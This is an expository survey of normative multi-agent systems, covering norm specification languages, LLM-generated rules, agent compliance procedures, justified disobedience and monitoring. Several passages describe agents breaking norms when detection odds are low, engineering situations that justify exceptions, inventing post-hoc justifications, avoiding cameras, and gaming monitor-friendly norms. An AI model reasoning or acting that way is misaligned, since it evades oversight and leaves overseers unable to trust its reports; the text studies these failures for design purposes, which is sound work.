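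The 2OPL interpreter runs in a loop. It observes what the agents do, updates its facts about the environment, activates any norm whose condition now holds, and checks the already active norms for missed deadlines and forbidden states. If it finds a violation, it applies the sanction itself by changing the facts, for example by lowering the pursuers' score. This makes bob unnecessary, but this approach only works for penalties that the interpreter can impose by changing a fact.

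A 2OPL obligation has no separate condition for lapsing. For Norm 1, a designer could work around this by requiring B to make the question "settled" and counting either an answer or a withdrawal as settling it. The log would then record that B fulfilled an obligation that A had cancelled. Linking 2OPL to N-2APL adds another restriction, because N-2APL prohibitions never expire. The team would have to permanently forbid "editing a file while the other agent has a claim on it" instead of starting and ending a prohibition with each claim.

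*On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) presents an earlier language of the same family that keeps violations and sanctions apart. One kind of rule turns facts into violations, and another turns violations into consequences. In the paper's railway example, being on the platform without a ticket is a violation, and a sanction rule attaches a 25-euro fine to it. Violations can also build on each other. Speeding is a violation, and speeding followed by failure to pay the fine in time can be another. Designers can therefore directly write the contrary-to-duty obligations that cause so much trouble in standard deontic logic.

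An agent can easily find out the penalty for a breach when the sanction is part of the norm. Writing sanctions as separate rules lets a designer vary the penalty according to circumstances and use one sanction for many norms. Either design would work for A and B, since they receive the same point for every breach.

### The "or else" clause

Social scientists have a similar list of parts, the institutional grammar, for rules in ordinary language. Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised it to analyse the rules that communities and governments make, and Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki later revised it. It divides Norm 1 as follows: each agent (the *attribute*) must (the *deontic*) answer (the *aim*) a direct question (the *object*) within a set number of steps (the *context*), *or else* the monitor must record a sanction point.

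The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) treats the "or else" part as a complete statement nested inside the first, with its own actor and duty, much like the norm that makes bob collect alice's fine. The grammar also allows degrees of force between requiring an action and leaving it optional, so an analyst can record that "should" is weaker than "must". In NPL(s), both would become obligations.

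The grammar alone does not produce a program. *IG Parser* (2025) presents software that people use to encode rules in this way for analysis. It distinguishes regulative statements, which describe what actors must or may do, from constitutive statements, which define the terms. An example of a constitutive statement would be "A direct question is a message that names the other agent and requests information". A program for Norm 1 needs such a definition as well as the norm, because it needs a way to produce the fact `asked(a,b,q)`.

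*Institutional AI* (2026) applies the grammar to language-model agents and argues that prompts contain prescriptions without a formal "or else". As a remedy, it proposes a governance graph, a formal structure outside the agents that attaches consequences to breaches. The argument holds even when a prompt threatens a penalty, because the threat is only more text unless a component outside the model detects breaches and applies the penalty.

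### Duties, powers and time

eFLINT, a language for formalising laws, contracts and other agreements, lets the programmer record to whom an agent owes an obligation, which NPL(s) and 2OPL do not. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) explains that each duty has a holder, who must act, and a claimant, who benefits if the holder does. The programmer can add conditions under which the duty counts as violated. In the paper's auction example, the auctioneer David ends the bidding on a watch, which creates a duty for Bob, the last bidder, to pay David.

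David can do this because eFLINT also represents *powers*, which are actions that change what other agents must or may do. A power differs from a permission because it can take effect even when using it is forbidden. An auctioneer who closes the bidding when the rules forbid it commits a violation, but the winner still owes the money. Asking a question under Norm 1 is a power because when A asks, B must answer. If the team later limited each agent to ten questions a day, it would have to decide whether an eleventh question would still oblige B to answer.

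eFLINT does not yet represent clocks. Bob's duty to pay becomes violated when the fact "undue payment delay" becomes true, and some other program or person has to decide when that is. The language also has no explicit means of ranking norms that conflict.

The event calculus, by contrast, is a logic for reasoning about time. The designer specifies which events start a property and which end it, and the property persists in between. A's question would start B's obligation to answer, and B's answer or A's withdrawal would end it. Software can compute from a log of messages exactly when B had an obligation or when an agent was under a sanction.

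### Language models as authors of norms

Few people who know how an auction or a hospital works can also write event calculus. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) tests whether language models can write it instead. Its method, genRTEC, first teaches a model the notation of the Run-Time Event Calculus, a version of event calculus for fast streams of events, and shows it some worked examples. It then lists an application's events and describes each concept in plain English. The model writes the corresponding rules without feedback.

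Kouvaras and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 five times each on seven applications. Three were agent protocols for negotiation, voting and argumentation. The other four were monitoring ships, public transport, activities on surveillance video and compliance with clinical guidelines. Each application had a handwritten specification of between 9 and 32 rules. The researchers fed the same events to the handwritten and generated rules and compared the resulting periods using the f1-score, which is 1 if the generated rules find all the right periods and no wrong ones.

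In each of the six applications with test data, at least one model had a perfect or almost perfect score. Claude was perfect on negotiation, voting, transport and video, and almost perfect on ships. GPT was perfect on argumentation. The clinical guidelines had no test data, but the generated rules were almost identical to the handwritten ones.

These results are for the best model in each case, and a team without a handwritten specification would not know which model that was. The errors also show why somebody has to check the output:

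- **"Or" became "and".** In the argumentation protocol, a concession takes effect if it is unobjectionable or if nobody objects to it. Claude sometimes required both, so concessions took effect much less often than they should have.
- **A rule was missing.** Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes when a new round begins. Old votes could then carry over and affect later decisions.
- **An obligation had an extra party.** GPT and Gemini sometimes included the merchant in a buyer's obligation to send a payment order to a server. The periods were still correct, but the names no longer matched those in the handwritten version, so the score fell. The program also ran more slowly.
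- **Some rules were superfluous.** These did not change the results.

The first two are the dangerous ones because the rules run normally but give wrong answers. The descriptions were also tidier than real policies usually are. Kouvaras and colleagues numbered the alternatives, stated when each property starts and stops, and warned the models about terms defined later.

*PolicyKG* (2026) used Mistral 7B, a small model, to classify 443 rules from institutional policies by type, such as obligation or permission. The model got 86.9 per cent right. It did worst on permissions, misclassifying 22 of 75 as obligations, because "may" can express either permission or possibility. A simple classifier that counted words reached 90.3 per cent on the same rules, so the model's size probably explains part of the failure. The mistake is still serious because if "B may edit unclaimed files" becomes an obligation,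 B will collect sanction points for leaving them alone.

Real rules also leave much of their context unstated. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a method for turning traffic rules into Prolog in which the model has to describe the situation in plain language before writing any code. For a rule about overtaking, the model might add that the line on the road makes it illegal to cross into the oncoming lane. Such additions are interpretations, and writing them out as sentences at least allows a lawyer who can't read Prolog to object to them.

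### Formal rules or plain text

Given these risks, a team might prefer to put Norms 1 and 2 in the agents' prompts and skip the translation. Recent models are good at applying rules in plain text. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used versions of the Wason selection task, a psychological test in which the subject picks the cases that could reveal a breach of a rule. Choosing which messages a monitor should inspect is the same problem. Without worked examples, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved 100 per cent of the problems about what people must or may do, and qwen3-32b, also a reasoning model, solved 98.8 per cent. Gemma3-4b, a much smaller model, solved 17.5 per cent.

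The main advantage of formal rules is that software can examine them before any agent acts, which can provide guarantees that high accuracy on test cases does not. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a legislator drafting traffic rules, who might check whether the rules could require a driver both to give way and not to give way, or whether they leave motorcycles without a speed limit. The designer still has to define what counts as a conflict. If one rule forbids crossing a red light and another says that paying a fine makes up for it, whether they conflict depends on what the fine is for.

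Software can also check whether enforcement works. Aştefănoaei and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores the possible runs of a system, to test whether every violation eventually leads to its sanction. Their basic language did not guarantee this, because imposing one sanction can create the conditions for another violation. With one version of eFLINT, a designer can search for runs in which every action was permitted but some agent still violated a duty. Such a search would find an agent that breaks no prohibition but never answers a question.

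Formal rules can also be unclear. An eFLINT programmer can write a definition that contradicts itself, such as "a bidder is ready if the bidder is not ready". For years, the language's main interpreter resolved such cases with results that users could not always predict. A newer interpreter reveals the problem by finding no consistent answer, or several. eFLINT also can't yet report which rules and events made a fact true, though the owner of a suspended agent would presumably want to know.

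Formal rules are faster and cheaper to apply when there are many events to check. Kouvaras and colleagues consider it too slow and expensive to have a reasoning model examine every message in a large marketplace, so they use the model only to write the rules. A Dutch data exchange enforces its governance rules and parts of European privacy law with a 1,543-line eFLINT specification. The newer eFLINT interpreter ran the exchange's most complex test scenario, which has 49 steps, in less than four seconds.

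Vague terms remain a problem for both approaches. European privacy law, for example, forbids "undue delay" without defining it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues separate three tasks: *interpretation*, which settles what the text of a norm means; *qualification*, which settles what a particular event counts as; and *assessment*, which determines whether anybody has complied. Only assessment becomes automatic once the other two are done. eFLINT lets the programmer mark a fact as open when a term depends on the situation. If the interpreter needs an open fact that has no value, it halts and requests one, whereas most of the other languages would treat the fact as false.

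When norms are written in a prompt, the agent does all three tasks at once whenever it decides what to do, and the monitor does them again afterwards. Both can make sensible exceptions that no programmer foresaw. But they may disagree, as they might over "not sure this function still works", and neither has to judge the next case the same way.

A and B can combine approaches. Norm 2 can be fully formal, since the file system records who claimed and edited what. For Norm 1, a program can count the steps and award the points, while a language model decides whether a message is a direct question and whether the reply answers it. If the system stores each of the model's decisions as a fact, together with the message concerned, B's owner can challenge a sanction point by disputing one recorded decision.

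## How an agent decides whether to comply

A gets an answer only if B decides to send one, however well a team writes Norm 1. B decides using whatever procedure its programmer gave it. A norm can affect the outcome by removing some of B's options, giving B a new goal or changing the penalty for an option. If B's procedure takes no account of norms, B will accumulate sanction points without changing its behaviour.

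Most symbolic agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, desires, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. Its programmer supplies a library of plans, and the agent picks the ones that suit its situation.

### Removing or labelling forbidden plans

The simplest way to make a BDI agent respect a prohibition is to delete forbidden plans before it chooses. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* (2026) describes an earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck that worked this way. Obligations added goals, prohibitions suppressed plans, and the agent could not break a norm on purpose. Suppose B is such an agent and is forbidden to edit A's file. If B can answer A's question about line 40 only by editing the file, it has no plan left and stays silent, even if A would have allowed the edit.

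*NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) presents a more flexible architecture and applies it to agents that carry out business contracts. A NoA agent checks whether all, some or none of the actions that would fulfil an obligation are consistent with its other norms. It keeps the forbidden options and uses this information when deciding what to do. B would therefore know that answering A would break Norm 2, but could still answer.

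### Ranking obligations against desires

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) settled conflicts among an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires by ranking them in a fixed order. Of the 24 possible rankings, they considered only the six that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs is engaging in wishful thinking. A *social* agent ranks obligations above desires, a *selfish* agent does the opposite, and a *stable* agent ranks its existing intentions above both. An agent that is both social and stable can therefore still break an obligation: if it already intends to go to the cinema when it ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, likewise define an agent's type by how it resolves such conflicts.

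A BOID agent stores its attitudes as if-then rules and uses them to build a set of conclusions. It starts from its observations and adds whatever its belief rules imply. Then it applies one rule from the next component in the ranking, goes back to its belief rules to work out the consequences, and continues until no rule applies. A rule cannot apply if the set already contains the opposite of its conclusion.

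Suppose A asks B a question while B wants to keep coding, and B believes it can't do both in this step. If B is social, it first applies the rule "if asked, answer". It then infers "not coding" from its beliefs, which blocks the desire to code. If B is selfish, it applies its desire to code first and then infers "not answering", so the obligation has no effect.

An agent that builds only one set of conclusions can miss the consequences of breaking an obligation. In an example that Broersen and colleagues take from Dignum and colleagues, Al owes one task to Bob and an incompatible task to Chris, and must tell Bob if he won't do Bob's task. The duty to tell Bob arises only once Al has decided against Bob's task, yet it should influence that decision. The task might be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete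 sets of conclusions, including such consequences, and then selects one.

The ranking between obligations and desires doesn't account for how much is at stake. A social agent gives up any desire that conflicts with an obligation, however minor the obligation. A selfish agent that wants to code ignores Norm 1 whether the penalty is one point or a thousand, unless somebody has also programmed it to want to avoid points.

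### Weighing the gain against the sanction

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, made these amounts count by giving each plan a utility:

utility of a plan = total value of the goals it achieves − total penalties for the norms it breaks

In one example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock breaks a prohibition and carries a penalty of 5. Failing to stop the water supply in time after detecting poison breaks an obligation and carries a penalty of 10.

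A plan that achieves both goals and breaks no norm has a utility of 43. One that achieves both but breaks a norm by building the shelter too soon has a utility of 38, and one that runs the hospital, gives up the camp and complies with every norm has a utility of 25. If no plan of the first kind exists, the agent breaks the norm, because the camp is worth more than the penalty.

The same arithmetic can lead an agent to do serious harm. Suppose that stopping the water would make it impossible to run the hospital. The agent then gets 33 if it achieves both goals and distributes poisoned water, but 18 if it stops the water and organises only the camp, so it distributes the water. The designer would have to set the penalty above 25 to prevent this, because under this procedure a norm protects people only as far as its penalty reflects the harm.

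Shams and colleagues deduct the penalty for every breach, as if a monitor detected them all. An agent that expects to escape detection some of the time should multiply the penalty by the chance of being caught. If that chance is p and the penalty is s, the agent benefits from a breach when it gains more than p × s. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* gives the example of an agent that chooses public transport and can either add buying a ticket to its plan or knowingly risk a fine. If a ticket costs 4 euros and the fine is 25 euros, travelling without a ticket saves money on average as long as inspectors catch fewer than 16 per cent of offenders.

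A norm that nobody monitors does not affect the decisions of this kind of agent, whereas a social BOID agent would still give the norm priority over its desires. The agent must also estimate p. If it underestimates how closely the monitor is watching, it will break norms it would have been better off keeping.

### N-2APL: when there isn't time for everything

An agent may be willing to fulfil all its obligations and still lack the time. N-2APL, the language in which Alechina and colleagues attach a deadline and a sanction to each obligation, deals with this by scheduling. The agent proceeds as follows:

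1. It turns each obligation into a goal with a deadline. The goal's priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction, so a reviewer writes a review to stay off the blacklist.
2. It keeps a list of prohibitions, each with a priority set in the same way.
3. It looks for a plan for each goal. The programmer has specified how long each plan takes and whether it is *atomic*. Two atomic plans cannot run at the same time. Reviewing a paper is atomic because it rules out reviewing another one, although the agent could eat a sandwich on a train meanwhile.
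4. It considers the plans one at a time, starting with the highest priority, and drops any plan that would violate a prohibition of higher priority than the plan itself.
5. If a plan is not atomic, the agent only checks that it can finish by its deadline, and runs it alongside the others.
6. If a plan is atomic, the agent inserts it into a queue ordered by deadline. The plan stays if everything in the queue can still finish on time. Otherwise the agent drops it.

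The agent repeats this whenever it considers a new plan, so an important new goal can displace something it had already scheduled. Alechina and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reviewer who has a family emergency. Suppose the reviewer has these tasks, all of them atomic:

| Task | Priority | Time needed | Due in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the emergency | Highest | 4 hours | 5 hours |
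| Review for a major conference | Middle | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| Review for a workshop | Lowest | 3 hours | 7 hours |

The agent schedules the emergency for the first four hours and the conference review for the next three. The workshop review is due before the conference review, so it would have to go between them. It would finish just in time, at hour 7, but the conference review would then finish at hour 10, two hours late. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the sanction. If it had always done whatever was due next, it would have finished the workshop review and missed the deadline for the more important conference review.

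Suppose the agent could instead pass the workshop paper to a colleague, which would take one hour. All three tasks would then fit, with the conference review finishing at hour 8. But if the workshop forbids sharing submissions, and the sanction for sharing one is worse than the sanction for a missing review, the agent rejects this plan in step 4.

N-2APL ranks priorities without giving them numerical values, so avoiding one serious sanction always outweighs avoiding any number of lesser ones. The agent would miss ten workshop reviews to deliver one conference review. Alechina and colleagues accepted this restriction to keep deliberation fast. If priorities were numbers that could be added together, finding the best set of plans would be NP-complete, and no known method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The N-2APL method takes time proportional to the square of the number of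 plans.

The resulting schedule is not always optimal. If one plan clashes with each of two others that have the same priority, the agent may choose the first plan and incur two sanctions instead of one. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance how long each plan takes. This is easier to predict for a robot on a fixed route than for a program looking for a bug.

A more practical problem is that the agent gives up on an obligation as soon as it can't meet the deadline. The sanction is then unavoidable, so the agent gains nothing by acting late. Under Norm 1, if B could not answer within the limit, it would not answer at all, even though A might still find a late answer useful.

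### Language models that have to work out the norm

A language-model agent has no separate component for any of these procedures, and the priority it gives to Norm 2 isn't written anywhere in its code. When it breaks a norm, researchers have to find out whether it ignored the norm or didn't understand it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, designed a test that separates these two explanations. A newcomer enters a small simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, with 5 to 9 other agents. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and must also follow a norm that nobody tells it about. The 50 norms cover where agents may go, how and when they may move, how they queue and who may use which seats or doors. The norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from its training. One, for example, requires agents to queue in a zigzag. A red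 X appears on any agent that breaks the norm.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each step it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. The researchers then freeze its final belief and test it with new starting positions and goals, in the same place and in a different one. They set up each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Task success measures the share of goals reached, while joint success requires reaching both goals without a single breach. In the familiar place, the results were:

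| Newcomer | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, inferring the norm | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, inferring the norm | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferring the norm | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Humans, best performance for each norm | 100% | 88.0% |
| Route planner that ignores norms | 100% | 0% |

Opus 5 almost always reached its goals but broke the norm in many of the tests. Its rate of reaching the goal while following the norm fell only slightly, to 51.3 per cent, when it was moved to an unfamiliar place. The human figure is inflated because it uses the best result for each norm and covers only 25 of the 50 norms.

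Stating the norm eliminated about five in six of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, so it would mostly comply once told the rule. For A and B, this is a good reason to put both norms in the agents' instructions rather than leave them to infer the rules from their sanction points.

The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their stated beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this without being sanctioned, but changed its mind only after it was sanctioned itself. Human participants reported relying mostly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

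Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its joint success rate on unfamiliar norms rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, and it still learned almost nothing from observing other agents.

### When the sanction is silence

Sanctions in NormGym are unusually easy to interpret because the red X appears immediately and on the right agent. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer that breaks a norm receives only the message "No response." The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, debates difficult exam questions with two other agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a smiley, beginning with the invented word "gramblix" or writing "drendal" in place of "and". There are 48 such norms, and the newcomer benefits from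 following them because it answers more questions correctly when the others share their reasoning.

A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates rarely learned the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. It did little better with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, in which a second model edits the newcomer's messages to fit the community's norm. The most successful version showed this model examples of acceptable messages and asked it to make the newcomer's message consistent with them, without first stating a rule. Messages then followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. The choice of model also mattered, with Gemma 4 31B averaging about 69 per cent across the different modules and GPT-5 Nano about 35 per cent.

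Some norms were much harder to follow than others. Modules complied about 61 per cent of the time when a norm required only a small insertion, such as a symbol or an emoji, but about 17 per cent of the time when it specified exactly how often a word must appear.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these too, and the better they followed the real norm, the more habits they copied. In one case the norm required one symbol, but the module's description also included a second symbol and two unnecessary words. They then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. An agent that knew which behaviour mattered could have dropped the sonnet to save words. With Gemma 4 31B, norm-following and accuracy both fell by more than half. The limit itself may explain part of the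 fall in accuracy, because it also leaves less room for reasoning.

Li and colleagues found the opposite when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a meaningless habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms tested. However, it had already mastered these norms, and the red X showed exactly which behaviour brought a sanction. Silence is much less informative, because an agent that gets no reply cannot tell which part of its message was wrong, or even whether the silence was a sanction. In a team like A and B's, the other agent might just be busy.

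### Breaking a norm for a good reason

The agents discussed so far break norms either by mistake or because they expect to gain from it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an intelligent agent should also be able to break a norm because following it would be wrong. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to cross at a green light. The robot sees a car running the red light and moves the other way. The norm of obedience is meant to serve the owner, but obeying here could kill them. Designers cannot list all such exceptions in advance. The paper also cites Singh and Singh's argument that an agent has a duty to violate a norm when following it would damage the value it is meant to protect.

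They distinguish four kinds of intentional breach, each of which calls for a different response:

| Kind of breach | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction the agent and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
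| Civil disobedience | An activist openly posts banned images from a video about breast cancer checks, to protest against the ban | Sanction the poster and record the protest for a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off an indifference to fines | Sanction the agent and ignore the case when reviewing the norm |

The choice between these responses depends on the agent's reasons. A justification gives grounds for not imposing a sanction, while an excuse shows that compliance was beyond the agent's control. The system waives a sanction only if the justification is relevant to the breach, agrees with the recorded account, is consistent with reliable evidence such as sensor logs, and is of a kind that the enforcement policy accepts. Even then, the breach stays on record so that people can see how often agents make exceptions.

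Slavkovik and colleagues also propose that an agent weigh the support for each option separately from the objections to it. An option is acceptable if its support at least equals the objections. In the example of the banned images, they give open protest a support of 8 against objections of 3, so it is acceptable. Obeying has a support of 4 against objections of 5, so it is not. Posting the images in secret fails in a similar comparison with open protest. The numbers are only illustrative, and a weakness of the method is that an agent that wants to break a norm could reach almost any verdict by adjusting the weights.

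An agent can also make up its reasons, since a language model can produce a plausible justification for nearly anything, even after the event. The monitor can check factual claims against the logs. If B edits A's file and reports that the release would otherwise have failed, the monitor can look up whether the tests were failing at the time. It could also require B to record its reason before the edit, so that B couldn't invent one later.

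Neither precaution works when the agent itself created the situation it gives as its reason. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. A driverless tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, which increases its reward, and then speeds to make up the time. Its justification would pass the check because the logs show that it was late. B could do the same by neglecting its own part of the program until only an edit to A's file could save the release.

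Alcaraz compared decision procedures on six small problems of this kind. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of them. Under the alternative procedures, an agent was responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent's first priority was to avoid breaches, its second was to avoid exceptions for which it was responsible, and its last was reward. The simplest of these procedures produced correct behaviour in four of the six problems, and the most elaborate in all six.

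Six tiny problems with fully predictable outcomes are only a start. The remedy also works only if the agent's owner installs it, because it has to be part of the agent's own decision procedure. A monitor for other people's trams must infer from the records whether a tram could have left on time.

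## Preventing breaches, detecting them and handling false reports

Each agent's owner controls its decision procedure, so the people who run a shared system usually have to enforce norms from outside the agents. They can do this in two ways. *Regimentation* makes it impossible to breach a norm. *Regulation by sanction* leaves the breach possible but attaches a consequence to it.

*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, combines fines and prevention in one programming language. In its underground station example, as in Aştefănoaei and colleagues' railway example, standing on the platform without a ticket leads to a fine. Being on a train without a ticket is a special kind of violation that the system never allows. Whenever the passenger tries to act, the interpreter first works out the resulting state and blocks the action if that state contains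 the special violation.

### What a designer can block

Regimentation makes breaches impossible, so nobody has to detect them, report them or choose penalties. It works whether or not the agent cares about sanctions. For Norm 2, a file lock would be enough and would take little effort.

Regimentation reduces flexibility. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that it rules out even justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. A lock on A's file would stay in place even if A had crashed and the release depended on correcting one line. The barrier must also be feasible to build, and it may slow down everyone who complies. Dastani and colleagues leave the platform open in their example because checking every passenger would cause queues. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes the drawback as a loss of autonomy, since regimentation prevents actions that a sanction would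 only discourage.

In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (2015), Alechina, Bulling and colleagues studied which norms a system can regiment. They represented the enforcer as a *guard*, a function that takes the history so far and returns the states the system may enter next. An ideal guard stops every breach, allows all compliant behaviour and always leaves at least one move open.

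Because of this last requirement, a guard may have to act early. In one of their examples, a system can take either of two paths, and one of them leads after three steps to a forbidden state, with no way to leave the path. By the third step no legal move remains, so the guard must block that path at the start. B could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose that while A is offline, B renames a function that A's file relies on. The program will not run until somebody updates A's file, and a lock stops B from doing so. Blocking the renaming would have been better, but the guard would have had to foresee the consequences. For some norms, the guard must look ahead as far as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state.

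Neither guards nor sanctions work for an obligation without a deadline, such as "B must eventually answer". A guard that makes B answer at once rules out later answers that would also have complied, but if the guard always lets B wait one more step, B can wait forever.

A deadline solves this problem in the model only because the model assumes that the system always moves on to some next state, so at the last allowed step the guard can disable every move except the answer. A real agent can do nothing, and blocking actions cannot prevent that. The team's software could freeze B's other tools until B replied, but that would be a penalty for silence, and B could escape it by sending "ok".

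Many forbidden actions also cannot be prevented, because a guard would have to recognise the breach before it happens. A file system can detect that B is about to save A's file, but whether a marketing agent's next post will mislead its readers is a matter of judgement. A filter that refuses every doubtful post will refuse many honest ones.

### Who monitors

Norms that rely on sanctions need a monitor. The monitor can be a central institution, other agents or the agent itself, and Yan and colleagues describe a model of sanctioning that combines all three.

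A central monitor can apply one standard to every agent. However, Criado and Such (2015) note in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that a single monitor limits performance when there are many agents, so some designers spread the work over several monitors. Peers may also notice things that the institution misses. For instance, agent A knows that agent B has not answered, without having to check a log. But peer monitoring has to be built into every agent by its programmer, and a peer may have reasons to keep quiet or lie.

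An agent that monitors itself has the best information about its breaches but the least reason to record them. For example, only B can tell whether it read A's question and ignored it. Self-monitoring may satisfy B's owner, but A's owner would have to trust B's report.

### What a monitor can conclude from part of the evidence

Much of the early work on monitoring assumed that the monitor observes every action. Criado and Such studied what a monitor can conclude when it misses some. If it observes a forbidden action, it can conclude that the agent has broken a prohibition, and if it observes a required action, it can conclude that the agent has fulfilled an obligation. But failing to observe an edit does not show that B left the file alone, and failing to observe an answer does not show that B stayed silent. In these cases, a monitor that doesn't observe every action has to report "unknown".

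Proving that an agent did nothing therefore takes much better coverage than proving that it did something. If A and B can also talk over a channel that the monitor does not log, the monitor can confirm an answer from B but can never rule one out.

A monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. In Criado and Such's example, three robots move between six offices at every step, and no robot may enter an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The first robot starts in office 1, the second in office 4 and the third in office 5. At the first step, the cameras record only the first robot, going from office 1 to office 2. At the next step, they record the third robot leaving office 1. It must have entered that office one step earlier, when the first robot occupied it, so it broke the norm. The cameras never record the second robot, but the only corridors out of office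 4 lead to offices 1 and 5, which were both occupied, so the second robot broke the norm whichever way it went.

Criado and Such tested this kind of reasoning in simulations with up to 250 robots. With cameras in 40 per cent of the corridors, a monitor that relied on direct sightings found 31 per cent of the breaches. One that also reasoned about the moves it had not seen identified 40 per cent, and detected another 12 per cent without knowing exactly which move the robot had made. The robots moved at random. A monitor would probably catch fewer robots that wanted to avoid detection, because they would choose corridors without cameras.

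Another approach is to change the norm to suit the monitor. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give the example of a 60 mph speed limit and a camera that can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. If a car passes at 80, the camera detects a breach. If it passes at 60 or 70, the verdict is undefined, because the camera can't distinguish these speeds. Their method replaces the norm with one that the monitor can check perfectly, here a limit of 70, and picks the replacement that misses the fewest breaches of the original. In another of their examples, a university requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge the quality of the feedback, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text.

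The drawback is that agents can follow the new norm while breaking the original one. If Norm 1 required only a reply of at least twenty words, B could comply by sending twenty useless words. Criado and Such also object that in some cases, such as laws and contracts, nobody is free to rewrite the norm to make it easier to monitor.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge things that no camera or log records directly, such as whether B's reply answers A's question. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 30 short stories about everyday norms such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. The models had to identify the norm, whether somebody had broken it and how bystanders had reacted. On average, 95 per cent of their answers were right when the stories were told in text and 84 per cent when told as comic strips.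 They did worst, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent, on stories in which a bystander also punishes others for failing to punish the offender.

Newer models may well do better, but the stories were easier than real logs because they were only about a hundred words long and nobody in them was trying to fool the judge.

Even an accurate judge can make mostly false accusations if breaches are rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 messages contain a breach, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of those messages and 95 per cent of the rest. It will flag nine or ten of the breaches, along with about 50 innocent messages, so about five flags in six will be wrong. Showing the judge only messages that another agent has reported would help, provided the reports are mostly honest.

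The verdict also depends on what information the judge has. Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini to decide which of their simulated agents had really broken a norm, and gave it the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions. The monitor used during the simulations was Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model chosen because it was cheap to run. It was given only the actions, as a real platform would be. Even GPT-5 mini made mistakes. It agreed with a more expensive judge on about 81 to 89 per cent of the agents, and it missed breaches more often than it reported false ones.

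### Blocking and punishing crime in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) directly compared regimentation with regulation by sanction. They ran 79 simulations in four studies and preregistered each one, fixing its hypotheses and conditions in writing before the main runs.

The simulated town had ten agents and was modelled on Emergence World, an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI. Nobody enforced the rules in the original, and a town of ten agents built on the Grok model lost them all within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok because this made it the hardest case. In each game hour, every agent took a turn in which it could talk, work, vote or use other tools. Four of the 39 tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

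The researchers enforced the rules with CoordX, a protocol that stores every action as a signed entry in a shared record. For regimentation, they added a rule that rejected any entry containing a crime, so the crime never took effect. For regulation by sanction, they let crimes happen. Victims and witnesses could report them, and an agent received a penalty as soon as a report against it was proven.

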